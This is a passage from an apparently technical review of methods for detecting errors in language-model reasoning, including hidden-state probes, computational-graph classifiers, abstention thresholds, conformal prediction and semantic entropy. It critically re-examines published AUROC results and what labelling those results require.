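| Probe on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.81 |
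| Text features | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe after removing the effects of length, difficulty and answer type | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Before the test, the researchers decided that a probe must beat the text features by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states. The probe fell short for both models, although the difference was larger than chance would explain. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, so the two signals partly complement each other. The probe was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model.

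The researchers then asked which errors the probe missed. They went back to various points in each wrong solution and had the model continue from there, usually eight or 16 times. If more than 10% of the continuations from a point, or from any later one they tested, reached the right answer, they counted the solution as still recoverable at that point. This gave three types of wrong solution. The table shows how often the probe still gave each type at least a 50% chance of being right by the end:

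| Type of wrong solution | Recoverable | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Not even from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Spoiled by a single step | Until that step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | Throughout | 49% | 47% |

These miss rates can be consistent with good calibration because only about a fifth of the 4B model's solutions were wrong. A solution with a 60% chance of being right is about twice as likely as average to be wrong, but a 50% cutoff still accepts it. Raising the cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

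The difference between spoiled solutions and near misses remained after the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the highest success rate of continuations from any tested point in the solution. It was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model but only 3.7 for the 4B model. This may be because a spoiled solution has settled on a wrong approach and reads like a finished one, while a near miss still shows signs of doubt.

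The hidden states don't make this pattern inevitable. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same layers, labeling wrong solutions with the success rates of the continuations. In the 8B model, the original probe rated a spoiled solution as more likely to be correct than a near miss in 76% of pairs, while the new one did so in 40%. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of this difference.

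### Locating the step that went wrong

Knowing where a solution went wrong is more useful than knowing only that it is wrong. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a length rule, which places the damage at the same fraction of every solution's length. The rule does fairly well because the damage usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

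A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the spoiling step. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find that step was right 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe was less accurate than the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five versions of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting but made no clear difference under another. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was one trained to predict success rates. It was right 43% of the time at best, compared with 50% for the length rule.

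The probes may have failed partly because the labels were noisy. The researchers estimated each success rate from only a few continuations, and two rounds of labelling disagreed about the type of failure for 84 of 815 solutions. In about half of the solutions, they had also mistakenly saved hidden states from an earlier step as those of the final step.

The spoiling step is also different from the first invalid step that a proof checker finds. A valid step can spoil a solution by leading to a dead end that the model never escapes, and an invalid step might do no harm if the model later corrects it. A continuation could even count as successful when its argument is invalid, because the researchers checked only the final answer.

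Formal deduction would allow a cleaner experiment, because a checker can label every step exactly. In the faulty proof about Max, the checker would mark line 2, which uses the lempus rule, as invalid. A researcher could then test whether the hidden states at that line differ from those at valid lines.

### Errors in the computational graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test of this kind in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, using individual steps by Llama 3.1 8B on Boolean expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A program checked the Boolean and arithmetic steps. A larger Llama model judged the steps in the word problems, and people reviewed many of its labels.

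Their method first replaces a component of each layer of the model with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate that component using only a few active features at a time. For each reasoning step, it then builds a graph that traces how the input tokens influence the output through these features. A classifier predicts whether the step is wrong from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they connect. It also uses the probability and entropy of the output.

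| Signal | AUROC, Boolean | AUROC, arithmetic | AUROC, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational graph | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best signal from output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Simple linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The graph beat every alternative on all three tasks, while the probes were barely better than chance. These were simple probes on the average hidden state of each step, so their failure doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information.

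The Boolean task is the closest to formal deduction, but only 0.2% of its steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the errors, the graph method would also have to flag 79% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 19 of about 20 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms. Because errors are rare, the AUROC is also uncertain, and with 20 errors in the test its margin of error would be about 0.12.

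The shape of the graph may matter less than the paper's title suggests. On arithmetic, removing the measures of how the graph is connected lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those of individual features' strength and influence lowered it to 0.88.

Zhao and colleagues also used the graph to correct an error. For the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active at that step. When the researchers set it to zero, the model added 7 to 14 instead and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These cases show that individual features can cause errors, but two chosen examples aren't enough to tell how often such a repair would work. Subhnil and colleagues describe a different experiment, in which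 pushing hidden states along a correctness probe's direction did not consistently improve accuracy.

The classifier did not transfer well between tasks. Each row gives its AUROC after training on a different set:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
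| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different in each kind of task, but that one classifier can learn several kinds at once. The second conclusion holds for arithmetic and word problems, but on Boolean expressions, training on all three tasks lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.65. The partial transfer between Boolean expressions and arithmetic could also come from their similar format, since both consist of short calculations on a nested expression.

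The method transfers poorly between tasks, which limits its practical value. A simple program can already check Boolean and arithmetic steps perfectly, so a learned signal would be most useful for prose that no program can check. But the classifiers trained on the two checkable tasks scored only 0.44 and 0.57 on word problems. To do better, a user would need labelled steps from the new task, access to the model's weights, and enough computing power to build a graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking and present it as a tool for studying why models fail.

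## Combining signals and deciding when to abstain

An uncertainty score can help the user decide whether to accept an output, check it further, or abstain (give no answer). Checking further might mean drawing more samples or having a person compare the formula with the sentence.

### What a threshold costs

Say a model writes 1,000 formulas and 60 of them are wrong. The user flags every formula whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This flags 70% of the wrong formulas (the detection rate) and 10% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate), or 42 wrong formulas and 94 right ones. The 864 unflagged formulas contain 18 errors, an error rate of 2.1%, down from 6% for the full set.

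Whether this threshold is good depends on the cost of human checks and missed errors. The next table assumes that a human check costs $5 and always finds the error, and that each missed error costs $100. The lower threshold flags 90% of the wrong formulas and 30% of the right ones.

| Policy | Checks | Errors missed | Cost of checks | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 60 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
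| Higher threshold | 136 | 18 | $680 | $1,800 | $2,480 |
| Lower threshold | 336 | 6 | $1,680 | $600 | $2,280 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The lower threshold is slightly cheaper here, because its 200 extra checks cost $1,000 and prevent $1,200 of errors. If a check cost $10, the higher threshold would be cheaper, at $3,160 compared with $3,960 for the lower one.

In general, a check is worth paying for when the probability of an error times the cost of the error exceeds the price of the check. If a check costs $5 and an error costs $100, any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong is worth checking. Applying this rule requires either calibrated scores or labelled examples to find which score corresponds to a 5% chance of error.

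If nobody is available to check the formulas, the user can discard the 136 above the higher threshold. This avoids 42 errors, but it is worthwhile only if a missing answer costs less than about $31. A user can also set two thresholds, then accept outputs below both, abstain on those above both, and pay to check only those in between.

### Four ways to combine signals

Different signals can catch different errors. Counts of grammar rules may not change when a model reverses a rule, for example, but the solver's answers might. Ganguly and colleagues tried four ways of merging their signals into one score:

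- a plain average of a few chosen signals
- a plain average of all the signals
- a weighted average, with weights based on validation performance or theoretical importance
- a learned combination, which uses logistic regression to predict errors from the signals

Logistic regression multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights that best fit a set of outputs already labelled right or wrong. These are the AUROC values for predicting whether the solver's answer was wrong:

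| Score | o3-mini, StrategyQA | DeepSeek V3, StrategyQA | o3-mini, ProofWriter | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.745 | 0.709 | 0.930 | 0.736 |
| Average of a few signals | 0.670 | 0.640 | 0.935 | 0.648 |
| Average of all signals | 0.762 | 0.680 | 0.995 | 0.614 |
| Weighted average | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.978 | 0.724 |
| Learned combination | 0.785 | 0.771 | 0.989 | 0.763 |

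The learned combination beat the best single signal by 0.03 to 0.06 in every column. The three averages did worse than the best single signal in six of their twelve results, although Ganguly and colleagues describe combinations as consistently better. Averaging fails when most of the signals are useless. For Gemini, agreement between the solver's answers scored 0.736 alone, but its average with many grammar statistics that were close to chance scored 0.614.

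Even the learned combination's lead is uncertain. The o3-mini column for ProofWriter seems to depend on a single wrong output, and in the other columns each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.10 to 0.12. Comparisons between two signals are somewhat more precise because both rank the same outputs, but a gain of 0.03 could easily be chance.

The results were also less consistent when Ganguly and colleagues predicted disagreement between the solver's answer and the model's direct answer. On StrategyQA, the learned combination beat the best single signal by 0.12 for DeepSeek V3, tied with it for DeepSeek R1, and trailed it by 0.07 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

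### The claim of 14% to 100% fewer errors

In their abstract, Ganguly and colleagues report that combining signals cuts errors by 14% to 100% "with minimal abstention". The published rates make it possible to work out roughly how many outputs the learned combination refused and how many of those were wrong:

| Model and dataset | Outputs refused | Of these, wrong | Error rate before | Error rate after | Reduction |
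|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 10 of 100 | 8 | 22.0% | 15.6% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V3, StrategyQA | 5 of 100 | 5 | 37.0% | 33.7% | 9% |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 5 of 94 | 1 | 1.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 10 of 198 | 7 | 18.7% | 16.0% | 15% |

The method abstained on only 5% to 10% of outputs, as claimed, but DeepSeek V3's 9% error reduction falls below the claimed range. The percentage reductions are also a poor guide to how well the method worked. All five of the DeepSeek outputs it refused were wrong, so no method could have done better by refusing five. The reduction was small because 32 other errors remained. The 100% reduction came from o3-mini, which made only one error, and the method refused that output.

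After these refusals, the accepted outputs still had error rates of 16% to 34% in three of the four cases, which is too high for most uses. Refusing more outputs would lower these rates. For Gemini on ProofWriter, refusing about 20% of the outputs based on solver agreement alone lowered the error rate from 18.7% to 10.6%.

### Fitting and scoring on the same outputs

A learned combination can score well just because it has memorised its examples. Fitting 20 unrelated, useless signals to 100 outputs, 22 of them wrong, and scoring the fit on the same 100 would give an average AUROC of about 0.80. The learned combination scored 0.785 for o3-mini on StrategyQA, on a set of that size.

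Ganguly and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for the learned combination, but this doesn't prove that they scored it on its training data. Many of their signals overlap, which leaves less room for overfitting. Also, a model fitted and scored on the same outputs would normally do at least about as well as its best input. When they predicted disagreement for Gemini on StrategyQA, the learned combination scored 0.795, while one of the grammar statistics scored 0.870 by itself, which suggests that they fitted and scored the combination on different outputs.

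For o3-mini on ProofWriter, though, only one of the 94 outputs is wrong, so they can't be split properly into a training set with errors for the regression to learn from and a test set with errors to detect.

Ganguly and colleagues also don't mention checking their thresholds on new outputs. They chose each one to give the largest relative reduction in errors while refusing at most 50% of outputs, but the published thresholds don't quite follow this rule. For DeepSeek V3 on StrategyQA, the learned combination of signals cut errors by 9% at its published threshold. It could almost certainly have cut more by refusing more outputs, since a weaker score, the average of a few signals, cut errors by 35% when used to refuse half of them.

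Researchers usually divide the labelled outputs into three parts. They fit the weights on one part, choose the threshold on another, and count errors only on the last.

### How many labels a threshold needs

Suppose the last part contains n accepted outputs and none is wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, about 89 outputs remained after the refusals, and none was wrong, so the bound is about 3/89, or 3.4%. This is higher than the 1.1% error rate measured before any refusals, so the experiment can't show that the refusals helped.

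If some of the accepted outputs are wrong, the user needs more labels to support the same claim:

| Errors among accepted test outputs | 95% upper bound | Outputs needed to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 126 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 210 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

These bounds assume that the researcher fixed the threshold beforehand. Someone who tries ten thresholds and reports one that let no errors through should use about 5.3/n instead of 3/n.

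Measuring the detection rate takes even more labelling, because only wrong outputs count towards it. In the example with 1,000 formulas, the 70% detection rate is estimated from 60 errors and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Narrowing this to 5 points would take roughly 320 labelled errors. At an error rate of 6%, that means labelling more than 5,000 formulas, and at 1%, more than 30,000.

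### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled cases to set a threshold that meets a user-chosen error rate α. It can return several answers instead of one, and the returned set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

For a deduction question, we could score each label as 1 minus the share of samples that gave it. With 99 held-out questions and an α of 10%, we compute the score of the right label for each question, sort the scores, and use the 90th lowest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a new question's set includes every label that at least 30% of the samples gave. If six samples answered "false" to "Max is bright" and four answered "unknown", the set contains both labels, and the user knows to check. If nine answered "false" and one answered "unknown", the set contains only "false".

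The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new question is like the 99 others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the general form for n held-out cases, assuming that no two scores are equal:

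> 1 − α ≤ P(score of the new case ≤ threshold) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This guarantee is an average over all questions and all possible held-out sets. With one particular set of 99 questions, the real rate would usually be between 83% and 95%. The single-label answers can also be right less than 90% of the time. If half the questions get all three labels, which always counts as a success, the single-label answers for the other half need to be right only 80% of the time for 90% overall.

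Conformal prediction can't detect confident errors either. If more than 10% of the held-out questions never get the right label from the model, the threshold rises to 1 and every set contains all three labels, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user no information.

### Keeping claims together with their support

A similar method can remove doubtful claims from a longer answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, give each a confidence score based on how often it appears in other answers to the same prompt, and drop the claims below a conformal threshold. This works for separate facts, but in an argument it can remove a step that later steps depend on.

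Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore aim for coherent factuality, which requires each claim in an answer to follow from the claims before it, the question, and facts the reader accepts as given. In their method, GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which, and a program removes any claim whose supporting claims are missing.

For example, suppose the model's answer about Max contains three claims. "Max is not bright" appears in all five alternative answers, so its risk is 0. "Max is a tumpus" appears in only three, perhaps because the others skip that step, so its risk is 0.4. The false claim "Max is bright" appears in only one, so its risk is 0.8.

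| Highest risk allowed | Filtering claims separately keeps | Filtering with the graph keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Max is not bright | Nothing |
| 0.4 | Max is a tumpus; Max is not bright | The same two claims |
| 0.8 | All three, including the error | All three, including the error |

At a risk limit of 0, filtering claims separately keeps a true conclusion but drops the step that supports it. The first error appears at a limit of 0.8. Rubin-Toles and colleagues find the limit at which the first error appears in each held-out answer, then set the final limit low enough to exclude errors from the required share of answers. With 99 answers and an α of 10%, they set it just below the tenth-lowest of these values. In one version, they also average each claim's risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.

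On competition problems from MATH, they reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. Filtering each claim separately missed the target rates for coherence. Removing unsupported claims afterwards made those answers coherent, but often overshot the target, deleting more claims than necessary.

The model can also use the filtered answers to try again. When the researchers asked it to fill in the gaps at an α of 5%, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%. With separately filtered answers, the rate fell only to 26%.

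A coherent answer may still be incomplete. At an α of 10%, only 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final answer, the same share as when claims were filtered separately. An empty answer also counts as a success, so the 90% figure means little unless the share of claims kept is also reported. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long answers, and people had to judge whether each claim followed.

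This filtering is mainly useful for arguments in prose, because a proof checker can find the invalid lines in a formal proof.

### Moving from synthetic theories to real documents

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could be swapped with any held-out case without changing the probabilities. Applying a threshold set on ProofWriter to an insurance contract would violate this assumption. ProofWriter states every premise in plain sentences, while a contract has ambiguous wording and relies on background facts that a solver doesn't have.

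The earlier threshold left an error rate of 2.1% when 6% of the formulas were wrong. If 20% are wrong on real documents, the error rate rises to 7.7% with the same detection and false-alarm rates. If detection also falls from 70% to 40%, because the new errors are misreadings that the model repeats in every sample, the error rate reaches 14.3%.

Changes this large can happen even between benchmarks. For example, o3-mini's solver pipeline was 94% accurate on ProofWriter but only 50% accurate on FOLIO. If a threshold chosen on ProofWriter still led to only 5% of the FOLIO outputs being rejected, at least 47% of the accepted outputs would be wrong, even if the signal ranked them perfectly.

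*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) confirms this danger on other tasks by comparing thresholds set on matching and mismatched data. When Llama 3.2 3B scored the claims, thresholds set on mismatched data frequently failed to meet the guarantee on all three datasets, especially on mathematics problems and questions from web searches. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), even rewording the prompt can weaken such guarantees.

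One partial remedy is to give more weight to the held-out cases that most resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meanings of the prompts, and it comes closer to the promised rate than standard conformal prediction on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. But reweighting needs held-out cases that resemble the new ones, and wumpus questions have little in common with exclusion clauses. It also can't correct for prompts that look alike but differ in how often the model misreads them.

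It is safer to label outputs from the documents the system will process. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 300 accepted translations of real contract clauses would support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, but only for similar contracts.

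## How formal outputs compare with open-ended answers

Most questions that people ask a language model come without formal premises, and no solver or proof checker can test the answers. In open-ended question answering, the model replies in free text, using its own knowledge or documents. Researchers have tried many of the same error signals on these replies as on formal outputs. If formal structure makes errors easier to detect, those signals should work better on formulas and proofs than on free text.

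### What a program can decide

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" three times, with "Canberra", "It's Canberra, not Sydney" and "Sydney". The first two answers agree, but a program can't establish this by matching words, because the second answer also contains "Sydney". By contrast, a solver can prove that the formulas W → T and ¬W ∨ T mean the same thing.

| | Formulas and formal proofs | Open-ended answers |
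|---|---|---|
| Whether two outputs mean the same | A solver can often prove it, if they use the same vocabulary | A person or another model has to judge |
| Whether a step is valid | A proof checker can decide | A person or another model has to judge |
| What varies between samples | Wording, structure and the reading of the premises | Wording, facts and the amount of detail |
| Errors that agreement can't reveal | The same unfaithful translation every time | The same false statement every time |

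Longer answers are even harder to compare. If one answer is "Canberra" and another adds the city's population, they agree on the capital, but the second could have the population wrong.

A formal program can also contain a false fact. On StrategyQA, the model supplies the premises itself, so it might write a formula stating that Sydney is Australia's capital. The solver would then draw valid conclusions from a false premise.

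### Semantic entropy on trivia, reading and arithmetic

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions. They asked for answers as brief as possible and sampled ten per question. These are the AUROC values for two of their four models:

| Dataset | Kind of question | Falcon 7B Instruct | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
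| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.791 | 0.784 |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| NQ-Open | General knowledge | 0.716 | 0.775 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 0.698 | 0.878 |

The choice of model can matter as much as the kind of question. On SVAMP, semantic entropy scored 0.18 higher for Llama 2 than for Falcon. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) reports scores of 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA for four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

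Entropy computed from the probabilities of whole answers, without grouping them by meaning, scored 0.66 to 0.84 for Falcon and Llama 2. That is better than the 0.52 to 0.70 for token measures on DeepSeek V3's SMT-LIB programs, possibly because a short answer is almost entirely the requested fact, while most tokens in a program are syntax. But the studies used different models and questions, so the gap may be unrelated to the form of the output.

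### Judging whether two answers agree

Semantic entropy can only be as good as the test that decides which answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) argues that this test is the main weakness of methods like this on free text. The test is usually an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Other tests measure how similar the sentences' embeddings are, which are lists of numbers that represent their content.

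They tried the common tests on 1,000 pairs of answers of each kind:

| Pair of answers | Test | Average similarity | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer and a copy with the key fact changed | General sentence embeddings | 0.91 | No |
| "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." | A language model's hidden states | 0.87 | No |
| "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Entailment model | 0.29 | Yes |
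| A full sentence and the bare name | Entailment model | 0.27 | Yes |

The embeddings confuse answers on the same topic, while the entailment model separates answers that differ only in length.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi trained a replacement test on answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to NQ-Open questions. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, and the training pulled right answers to the same question together and pushed wrong answers away from them. The test takes the question as input along with each answer, so it can learn which part of the answer matters.

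The new test improved results in 120 of 126 combinations of method, model and dataset, half of them involving questions about images. It raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA, from 0.488 to 0.719 on WebQuestions, and from 0.674 to 0.725 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. It also cut the time for comparing answers from over a second per question to about 0.03 seconds.

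However, the starting score of 0.577 on TriviaQA is unusually low compared with the 0.78 to 0.84 that semantic entropy scored there in the other two studies, so much of the gain may come from fixing a baseline that did badly on these particular answers. Raveendran and colleagues also replaced the entailment model with groups of similar embeddings, and AUROC rose by only 0.004 on average for the two models in the table. They also tuned their method's settings separately for each model and dataset.

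Answer length could explain the difference. Raveendran and colleagues asked for brief answers, which have fewer extra words that could lead an entailment model to misclassify equivalent answers as different. The equivalence test is probably a serious weakness for answers in full sentences and a minor one for answers of a word or two.

A solver avoids these mistakes when the formulas share a vocabulary. Repeated errors go undetected with or without a solver. Hoche and colleagues report that their test correctly groups identical false answers together, and semantic entropy then indicates certainty even though the answer is false.

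### Widespread misconceptions

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, so models often give the same false answer with confidence. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used it to compare signals from a model's output with probes on its hidden states. P(True) in this table is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when it judges a proposed answer:

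| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The probes did far better here, but their advantage depends on the questions. For Qwen2 7B on three sets of more ordinary questions, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95. A simple rule that checks whether an answer's hidden state is closer to the average for right answers or for wrong ones scored 0.91 to 0.97.

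The probe comparison also used answers supplied by the dataset instead of the model's own. TruthfulQA pairs right and wrong answers to the same question. Semantic entropy normally gives each question one score, so it could not distinguish the two answers even if it measured uncertainty well. P(True) scores each answer separately, so its poor results are better evidence that output signals miss misconceptions.

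A probe trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly. Its average AUROC on the three ordinary sets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but barely helped the smallest GPT-2. On a fourth set, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probe scored below chance, at 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

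Probes also beat semantic entropy on trivia, by a smaller margin. Dakhmouche and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA questions and judge its own answers, then trained a probe on the resulting hidden states. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.90, which is 0.05 to 0.11 above semantic entropy.

In formal deduction, the counterpart of a misconception is a rule that the model reverses in every sample. A similar experiment could train a probe to distinguish between a faithful and an unfaithful formula for the same sentence. A program could generate thousands of these pairs from synthetic premises without manual labeling.

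### Text and program signals on StrategyQA

Ganguly and colleagues come closest to comparing the two forms directly. For StrategyQA, they measured agreement between a model's direct answers, agreement between the solver's answers to its SMT-LIB programs, and grammar entropy. These are the AUROC values for predicting whether the solver's answer is wrong:

| Signal | o3-mini | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|
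| Agreement between direct answers | 0.737 | 0.602 |
| Agreement between solver answers | 0.742 | 0.620 |
| Grammar entropy | 0.745 | 0.709 |

The three signals are practically tied for o3-mini. Its 22 wrong and 78 right outputs make 1,716 wrong-right pairs, and grammar entropy ranked only about 14 more of them correctly than agreement between direct answers did. For DeepSeek V3, grammar entropy led by 0.11, but each score has a margin of error of about that size.

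Ganguly and colleagues conclude that agreement signals work best on questions that depend on knowledge. Their best example is DeepSeek R1, for which agreement between direct answers scored 0.784, clearly higher than the grammar statistics. But for the two models in the table, grammar entropy was the best single signal.

The close scores for o3-mini could mean that all three signals mainly reflect how hard the question is. A hard question may lead a model to vary its direct answers, its programs and its choice of grammar all at once. Grammar entropy would then predict errors without showing anything specific about the formulas. The learned combination of all the signals reached only 0.785 for o3-mini, which fits this explanation.

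These results also show that an exact equivalence test isn't enough. A program can compare the solver's answers exactly because they are simple labels, but their agreement still scored only 0.742 and 0.620.

The table can't show which form makes errors easier to detect, because all three signals predict errors in the solver's answers. Agreement between direct answers may predict errors in the direct answers themselves much better or much worse than it predicts the solver's errors.

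### Asking a model to rank its own solutions

Several solutions can reach the same answer by different reasoning, and a model might still consider some of them better than others. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, turn this into an error signal:

1. The model writes five solutions to a question.
2. A program draws four random pairs that link all five solutions, and the same model judges which solution in each pair is better.
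3. A Bradley–Terry model, which gives each solution a strength that determines its chance of winning, estimates the results of all possible pairs.
4. PageRank, the method that Google used to rank web pages, converts these estimates into shares that add up to 1.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has five rankings.

"Structural" here refers to the rankings, not to the structure of a proof. The signal combines uncertainty within each trial with instability between trials. Suppose there are two solutions and two trials. If one trial gives the solutions shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, each trial has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The average shares are 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. The difference of 0.53 bits measures how unstable the ranking is between trials. If both trials gave shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the ranking would be perfectly stable, but the two solutions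 would be tied within each trial.

Chaudhury and colleagues tested the method with five models on eight benchmarks. None of the benchmarks requires a formal proof, despite the "logical reasoning" in the title. These are the AUROC values on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Answer agreement | Ranking instability | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.816 | 0.789 | 0.843 |
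| DeepSeek R1 | 0.759 | 0.640 | 0.784 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.694 | 0.529 | 0.718 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.839 | 0.609 | 0.871 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.817 | 0.608 | 0.853 |

Ranking instability had a lower AUROC than answer agreement for every model, but adding it to agreement always raised the AUROC, by 0.02 to 0.04. The rankings therefore seem to contain some information that agreement misses on mathematics problems. The method needs 20 comparisons per question in addition to the five solutions.

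The definition of an error favours answer agreement. A question counts as unreliable unless all five solutions are right, so any real disagreement among them makes it unreliable. Agreement can miss only the questions on which all five solutions give the same wrong answer. On AMC-23, another set of competition problems, agreement had an AUROC of 1.00 for all five models.

This definition also makes it possible to estimate how well the rankings detect repeated errors. If the scoring program recognised all equivalent answers, agreement's AUROC of 0.816 for Claude means that all five solutions gave the same wrong answer on 37% of its unreliable questions. The rise to 0.843 then implies that the rankings separated those questions from reliable ones with an AUROC of about 0.57. The corresponding AUROCs for the other models are between 0.54 and 0.60. These estimates may be too low, because the scoring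 program could have marked some right answers as wrong.

On HotpotQA, adding the rankings made selective prediction worse. Chaudhury and colleagues measured this with Sel-AUC, where higher is better. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer agreement scored 0.839 alone and 0.742 when combined with the rankings. They had three versions of the combination and seem to have reported the best one for each model and dataset, since another version scored 0.681 here. Reporting only the best version probably inflates the gains they report elsewhere, which reach 13 points.

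On HotpotQA, Claude's preferences among solutions were nearly even whether its answers were right or wrong. One proposed explanation is that solutions to factual questions resemble one another, which gives the model little basis for preferring any of them.

On mathematics problems, more even preferences went with higher accuracy. For Claude on MATH-500, accuracy correlated positively with evenness within a trial (0.42) and negatively with instability between trials (−0.37). Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that several plausible solution methods remain in competition. Another explanation may be that the model has no reason to prefer one solution when all five are right, but does when some are wrong.

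One experiment tested whether the model's judgments matter by replacing them with random ones on 993 arithmetic problems. The average AUROC of ranking instability fell from 0.81 to 0.57, but for DeepSeek R1 it fell only from 0.84 to 0.75. Random judgments contain no information about errors, so some other part of the procedure must account for most of DeepSeek R1's score.

### Why these scores don't isolate structure

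Semantic entropy scored 0.67 to 0.88 on short open-ended answers, which is similar to or better than the 0.62 to 0.74 that solver agreement scored on programs. Grammar entropy scored higher, at 0.93 on ProofWriter, but that result seems to depend on a single wrong output. These scores are not evidence that error signals are better for formal outputs, but the studies differ too much to rule it out.

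They don't even count the same thing as an error:

| Study | Samples per question | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | 100 programs for grammar entropy | The solver's answer is wrong |
| Raveendran and colleagues | 10 answers | A separate answer, sampled with little randomness, is wrong |
| Hoche and colleagues | 20 answers | A separate default answer is wrong, according to a language model |
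| Chaudhury and colleagues | 5 solutions | At least one of the five solutions is wrong |

The answer format alone can also change the AUROC. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, and a signal identifies every guess. With two labels, half of the guesses are right by luck, and the signal can't distinguish these from the wrong ones. In free text, a guess is almost never right, so the same signal has a higher AUROC.

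| Answer format | Wrong answers | Lucky right answers | AUROC of a signal that identifies every guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 20% | 20% | 0.875 |
| True, false or unknown | 27% | 13% | 0.91 |
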